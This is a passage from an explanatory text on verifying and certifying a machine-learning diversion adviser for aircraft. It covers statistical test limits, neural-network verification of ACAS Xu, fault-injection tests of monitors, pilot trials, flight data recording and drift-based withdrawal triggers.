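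Even a perfect monitor would not make a poor model useful. If the model produced rankings at random and the monitor withheld every bad one, the crew would rarely get any advice.

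## Which tests show that the failure behaviour works, before and after entry into service?

Every requirement in the trace needs a test that can support it. A run through 3,000 past diversions can show how well the adviser ranks airports, but not whether the failure message appears when its computer crashes. Developers therefore combine several methods before approval. They also keep checking in service, because some faults are too rare to turn up in any test programme. (All figures for the adviser in this section are illustrative.)

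| Method | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The manual has a procedure for every message | Whether crews follow it |
| Analysis | No single power failure stops both the adviser and its timer | Whether the built equipment matches the drawings |
| Formal proof | Extra fuel never lowers an airport's score | Whether the fuel figure is right |
| Simulation | The monitors catch 90% of wrong rankings in simulated diversions | Conditions missing from the simulator |
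| Fault injection | The ranking disappears within 2 seconds when weather data become too old | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Flight test | The real datalink, sensors and display work together | Rare events |
| Trials with pilots | Crews understand the failure message and turn to the checklist | The exact rate of crew error |

### The rule of three

The earlier formula for test cases without an error has a handy approximation. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p, the number of independent trials needed is:

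n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. With no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing 10⁻⁵ then takes about 470,000 trials. If the developer repairs the fault instead, the count normally restarts from zero because the repaired system is a new version. Flight testing can't provide nearly that many trials. A hundred flight hours without a failure show only that the rate is below about 3 per 100 hours.

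Computing time often doesn't limit how many cases can be tested. Software can generate 30 million pairs of runway length and landing distance, run the conventional runway check on each and mark the answers automatically. At a millisecond per case, that takes a little over 8 hours. Testing the ranking model takes much longer because experts have to decide which airport was best. At 10 minutes per case, 300,000 cases would take 50,000 hours of expert time, or about 28 working years. This is another reason not to rely on the trained model to meet the strictest limits on failure rates.

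### What simulation adds

A simulator can combine a brake fault, a wet runway and a late weather report whenever the tester wants. It can also repeat the case with only one condition changed, which no test flight can do.

However, the rule of three then applies to the simulator's diversions, which may differ from real ones. If 2% of real diversions involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a datalink that delivers old messages twice, the adviser might fail in all of them. Thirty million simulated runs without a failure would not rule out a real failure rate of 2%, and neither would another 30 million.

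The developer can reduce that 2% by replaying recorded diversions in the simulator and investigating every mismatch. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes earlier work on a driverless train that treats this "reality gap" in synthetic data as a safety concern in its own right. Which parts of the simulation must be realistic also depends on the claim being tested. Testing how fast a message appears requires the real computer and realistic data traffic but only crude weather, while testing the rankings requires realistic weather but no cockpit.

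### Proving what a network will do

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those between test points. The best-known example in aviation is ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X that gives turn advisories to uncrewed aircraft. Researchers replaced its lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five inputs, has 300 hidden nodes and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories.

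*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't prove that the networks have no faults. By the rule of three, even if none of those encounters had produced a failure, the true rate could be as high as 2 failures per million encounters.

Their method relies on the simplicity of each node, which passes a positive value on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once it is settled which nodes are "on", the whole network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input breaks the rule. A network with two nodes shows the idea:

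h₁ = max(0, fuel − 2), h₂ = max(0, 2 − fuel)

score = 50 + 2h₁ − 20h₂

The proof must show that extra fuel never lowers the score. Each extra tonne adds 20 points below 2 tonnes, where only h₂ is on, and 2 points above 2 tonnes, where only h₁ is on. Both nodes are off at exactly 2 tonnes, where the two cases meet, so every fuel load is covered.

With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex leaves nodes undecided for as long as possible and splits a case in two only when necessary.

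Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45. On 42 networks they proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the checks on four more timed out. A third property failed on 35 networks, and the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. They also found an input for which one network's output differed from the original table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulation, which they planned to correct by retraining.

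Verification has progressed a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes each. Three tools answered all of them, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The leading tools calculate the range of values that each node can take, and split a case only where that range is too wide to give an answer.

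The same competition shows where the limits now lie:

- **Component wear:** seven tools answered all 62 questions about Collins Aerospace networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts.
- **A large image classifier:** the winning tool answered all 18 questions about a network with 138 million parameters. These concern changes to the pixels of particular pictures, so they cover only a tiny part of what the network could receive.
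- **Small transformers:** the winner proved 123 of 200 properties of image models with about 70,000 parameters. They use the same basic design as language models but are far smaller.
- **Deliberately hard cases:** on 60 questions about image classifiers, the best tool answered 63%.

The adviser's ranking model has 1,281 parameters, about a tenth as many as one ACAS Xu network, so it is probably feasible to prove that extra fuel never lowers an airport's score anywhere in the ODD. Dedicated verification tools are now much more capable than the general analysis software that got no answer on Lockheed Martin's small network in 2020.

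### What the proofs leave out

Each ACAS Xu proof covers one output of one network. A proof that the network advises "strong right" doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on later advisories and on how both aircraft fly. Similarly, a proof about the adviser's fuel rule would still hold if a lost brake-fault message sent the crew to Airport A. Nobody can write "the airport that experts would choose" as a formula, so the quality of the ranking has to be tested statistically.

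A smaller gap is that verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues added safeguards against rounding errors in their own tool but could not guarantee its answers. Ladner and colleagues checked every claimed counterexample on fixed software versions, but warn that cases very close to the limit can change from pass to fail depending on how the calculation is done.

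Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the runner-up, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (an AI wrote the code from their prompts), never did. One tool reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but that set contains few false properties that could expose a mistake, and the tool gave ten wrong answers on other problems. A developer should run at least two unrelated tools, or use one that produces a proof that a simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

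### Breaking the adviser on purpose

Fault injection means putting a known fault into a working system and watching how it responds. Fault-injection tests of the adviser could start with five faults, each injected during a diversion with a ranking on the screen or on request.

| Injected fault | Required mode | Time limit | What the crew must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale weather: hold back new reports for Airport C | Reduced advice | 2 seconds after the report passes 70 minutes | "NO RANKING. C weather 71 min old", with the old report still readable |
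| Wrong runway record: change Airport A from 2,100 to 2,400 metres | Advice withheld | 2 seconds after the performance software returns its own figure | "NO RANKING. Runway A: sources differ" |
| Frozen fuel data: hold the reading at 6 tonnes | Reduced advice, without fuel figures | 3 minutes | "NO RANKING. Fuel data invalid" |
| Overconfident model: report 99% confidence in a ranking that reverses with 1 knot of wind | Advice withheld | Before any ranking appears, and within 5 seconds of the request | "NO RANKING. Result failed a check" |
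| Dead monitor: stop the input monitor | Failed | 10 seconds | "ADVISER FAILED. Use diversion checklist", in amber with a sound |

A run passes only if the mode, the time and the message are all correct. It fails, for example, if the right message takes 40 seconds to appear, or if the ranking disappears on time but no reason is given.

Writing the criteria can expose mistakes before anyone runs a test. The mode table has no entry for invalid fuel data, and its "reduced advice" mode keeps the fuel checks on the screen. Those checks would be wrong with a frozen gauge, so the developer has to add a version of the mode that removes every fuel figure. The 3-minute limit comes from the fuel flow. At 2.4 tonnes an hour the aircraft burns 40 kilograms a minute, so a monitor that compares the gauge with the flow meters and allows a 100-kilogram difference takes 2.5 minutes to detect a frozen gauge.

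The wrong runway record is harder to catch, because the adviser can detect it only if the performance software uses a different database. If both take their data from the same supplier, the tester should change both records. The adviser will then show Airport A as usable although the aircraft needs 2,300 metres with the brake fault. Adjusting the monitors would not fix this, so the developer would have to control the data before they reach the aircraft.

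The overconfidence test checks that a high confidence figure can't override another monitor. It doesn't cover an overconfident ranking that breaks no rule, so the developer also has to count how many wrong rankings get past the other monitors when the confidence monitor is useless.

A monitor that keeps running but approves everything is more dangerous than one that stops, which is fairly easy to detect, so the test campaign should include both failures. The adviser could give each monitor a known bad case every minute and declare a failure if the monitor accepts it.

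The timing of a fault matters as much as its type, so testers should inject each fault in the cruise, while the adviser is recovering from an earlier fault, and just after the crew have turned towards an airport. They should also inject faults in pairs, clear faults to check the recovery, and do some runs without faults to check that the ranking stays. Testing five faults at six moments, with 20 repeats of each combination, takes 600 runs for the single faults alone.

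The campaign can also provide evidence for the safety assessment's earlier assumption that the failure message is missing in at most 1 adviser failure in 1,000. By the rule of three, the developer needs 3,000 injected crashes with no missing message to support that figure. The crashes should be varied, because 3,000 repeats of the same crash are close to a single trial.

### Trials with pilots

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) observes that current assurance relies on automation handing its task to a human when there is a safety concern. The adviser's degraded modes also rely on this handover, so a test that checks only whether the right message appears does not show whether the human can take over the task.

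The most informative scenario gives the crew plausible wrong advice, such as the missing brake fault that puts Airport A first. An absurd recommendation would test very little, because any pilot would reject it. Most of the other advice has to be right, or the crew will learn to distrust the adviser in a way that they would not in service. A session might have six diversions:

- three with correct advice
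- one with the missing brake fault
- one in which the best-ranked airport is full of other diverting traffic
- one in which the adviser fails after the crew have turned

A crew that has caught one wrong ranking will watch for the next, so only the first is a fair test. The order of the cases should therefore vary between crews, and a second group should fly the same cases without the adviser.

The participants should be pairs of airline pilots from several airlines, with a realistic mix of captains, first officers and experience, rather than the developer's own test pilots, who know too much about the system. The number of crews limits what the trial can show. If none of 20 crews accepts the wrong airport, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. If five do, it could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in this rate from 10% without the adviser to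 40% with it, the trial would need about 32 crews in each group, or 128 pilots altogether. The Hanover experiment had eight pilots per group.

The observers should record which airport the crew chose, whether they checked the landing distance on separate equipment, how long they took to notice the error, and what they did after each message. Afterwards, the observers should ask each pilot separately what the message meant, because a crew can do the right thing even if only one pilot understood it.

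This evidence would support compliance with CS 25.1302, the cockpit design rule. According to EASA's summary, the first three parts of the rule are meant to keep the design from causing errors, and the fourth requires the design to help crews manage the errors they still make. The accompanying guidance covers controls, information presentation, system behaviour and error management, and treats the probability of an error as impossible to predict. The developer should therefore not derive a failure rate for the safety assessment from the result "2 of 20 crews". It is more useful to find out why those two crews accepted Airport A, change the display, and repeat the trial with new crews.

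### Rating what the pilots had to do

Test pilots also need a consistent way to report how serious a problem was. In Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), Joslin, a former FAA and military test pilot, proposes the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale. The evaluator asks whether the pilot intervened, whether the flight could continue using normal procedures and, if not, whether the aircraft or any person was in danger. Finally, the evaluator asks whether an existing procedure was enough or the pilot had to adapt or invent one ("ad hoc").

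| Condition | Existing procedure | Ad hoc procedure | What the pilot avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Level 1) | 1 | 2 | Inconvenience |
| Abnormal (Level 2) | 3 | 4 | Minor damage or injury |
| Emergency (Level 3) | 5 | 6 | Major damage, serious injury or death |

Joslin also wants evaluators to check whether each intervention was appropriate, since a pilot can reduce the safety margin by overriding a system that was right. In tests of the advisory AI, this check would identify crews who reject good advice.

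The scale is quick to use, and its distinction between existing and ad hoc procedures is valuable because a crew that has to improvise has found a gap in the manual. But Defense Acquisition Magazine defines an intervention as interrupting or overriding a task that automation is performing or ignoring. An advisory AI does not fly the aircraft, so the nearest equivalent is rejecting its advice. Suppose a crew with a brake fault rejects Airport A after using the normal landing-distance procedure for that fault. Because the condition is abnormal, the rejection is rated 3 and "minor damage", even though it may have prevented the aircraft from running off the runway. An evaluator should separately record the likely result of following the advice.

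A more serious problem is that the flow chart does not detect automation bias. A crew that accepts the wrong airport has not intervened, so the run gets the same rating as a flight where nothing went wrong. The scale needs an extra entry for cases where the crew should have intervened but did not.

### What to record in service

Besides the monitor results that EXP-08 covers, EASA's objective EXP-09 requires enough data to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how the crew interacted with it, as well as a way to retrieve the data. Recording should start and stop automatically. EASA distinguishes three uses:

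| User | Purpose | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| The airline | To see how crews use the adviser and whether safety measures work | Ordinary recorder |
| The developer | To find unexpected behaviour and drift | Ordinary recorder |
| Accident investigators | To reconstruct the sequence of events | Crash-protected memory that keeps data without power |

Airlines that operate certain large aeroplanes already have to run flight data monitoring, which analyses recordings from everyday flights. The adviser's data can go into the same programme. EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R* amended the guidance on these programmes in December 2025.

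For the adviser, a useful record would contain the versions of the model and databases, every input with the times it was observed and received, the scores, the monitor results, each change of mode, what each pilot's screen showed, what the pilots pressed, and where the aircraft landed. Without the screen contents, which are easy to forget, an investigator could know that the adviser ranked Airport A first but not whether either pilot saw it. EASA also wants data from before a problem as far as possible, so the software should already be recording when an alarm occurs.

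### Drift, and when to withdraw the function

The adviser's model is frozen, but the conditions it operates in change, which is known as drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because the airline opens colder routes. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes, for example because an airport stops accepting diverted aircraft at night.

Data drift is the easier kind to detect, because every flight supplies inputs even if it never diverts. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) includes a check that operating conditions match the training distribution. Suppose 10% of the airports in the training data had a crosswind above 20 knots, but 14% do in a month with 2,000 flights. If the flights are independent, chance would typically move the figure by about 0.7 percentage points, so a rise of 4 points is very unlikely to be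 chance. One stormy week could still cause it, so the developer should compare the month with the same month in earlier years.

Changes in the error rate take much longer to detect. The developer would need roughly 900 diversions to have an 80% chance of noticing that the model's error rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, which is nine years of data from an airline that has 100 diversions a year. A more practical method is to run the frozen model on the ground with data from ordinary flights, record which airport it would have recommended at a random moment, and have experts label 100 cases a month. This gives 900 cases in nine months and can also reveal concept drift.

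Under Issue 02's provision ORG-03, organisations should run a continuous safety assessment of this kind, but the guidance leaves much of the detail to them. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague or depends on processes led by developers and operators. In its paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA suggested that regulators ask applicants how they will detect and manage drift, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The developer and the airline should agree on the answer before approval, including thresholds and a named person who can act on them.

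| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The adviser lists an unusable airport as usable, even once | Switch off the ranking and the "usable" labels across the fleet the same day |
| A monitor stops without a failure message | Switch off the adviser on that type of installation until the developer finds the cause |
| The monitors reject more than 3% of rankings in a month, when 1% is normal | Investigate within a week |
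| More than 1% of flights on a route fall outside the ODD | Switch off the ranking on that route |
| Experts reject more than 3 of the 100 monthly cases | Label another 300 cases at once, and switch off the ranking if the error rate is above 2% |

The last trigger has two stages because small samples are noisy. With a true error rate of 1%, more than 3 errors in 100 cases would occur by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly once in four years. Switching off the AI across the whole fleet each time would be excessive, so the first stage is to label 300 more cases.

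Withdrawing an advisory system is easier than withdrawing a system that flies the aircraft, because the crew can still choose an airport themselves, but only if they have kept practising. An airline that plans to rely on withdrawal as a safety measure should therefore include diversions without the advisory system in its regular simulator training.
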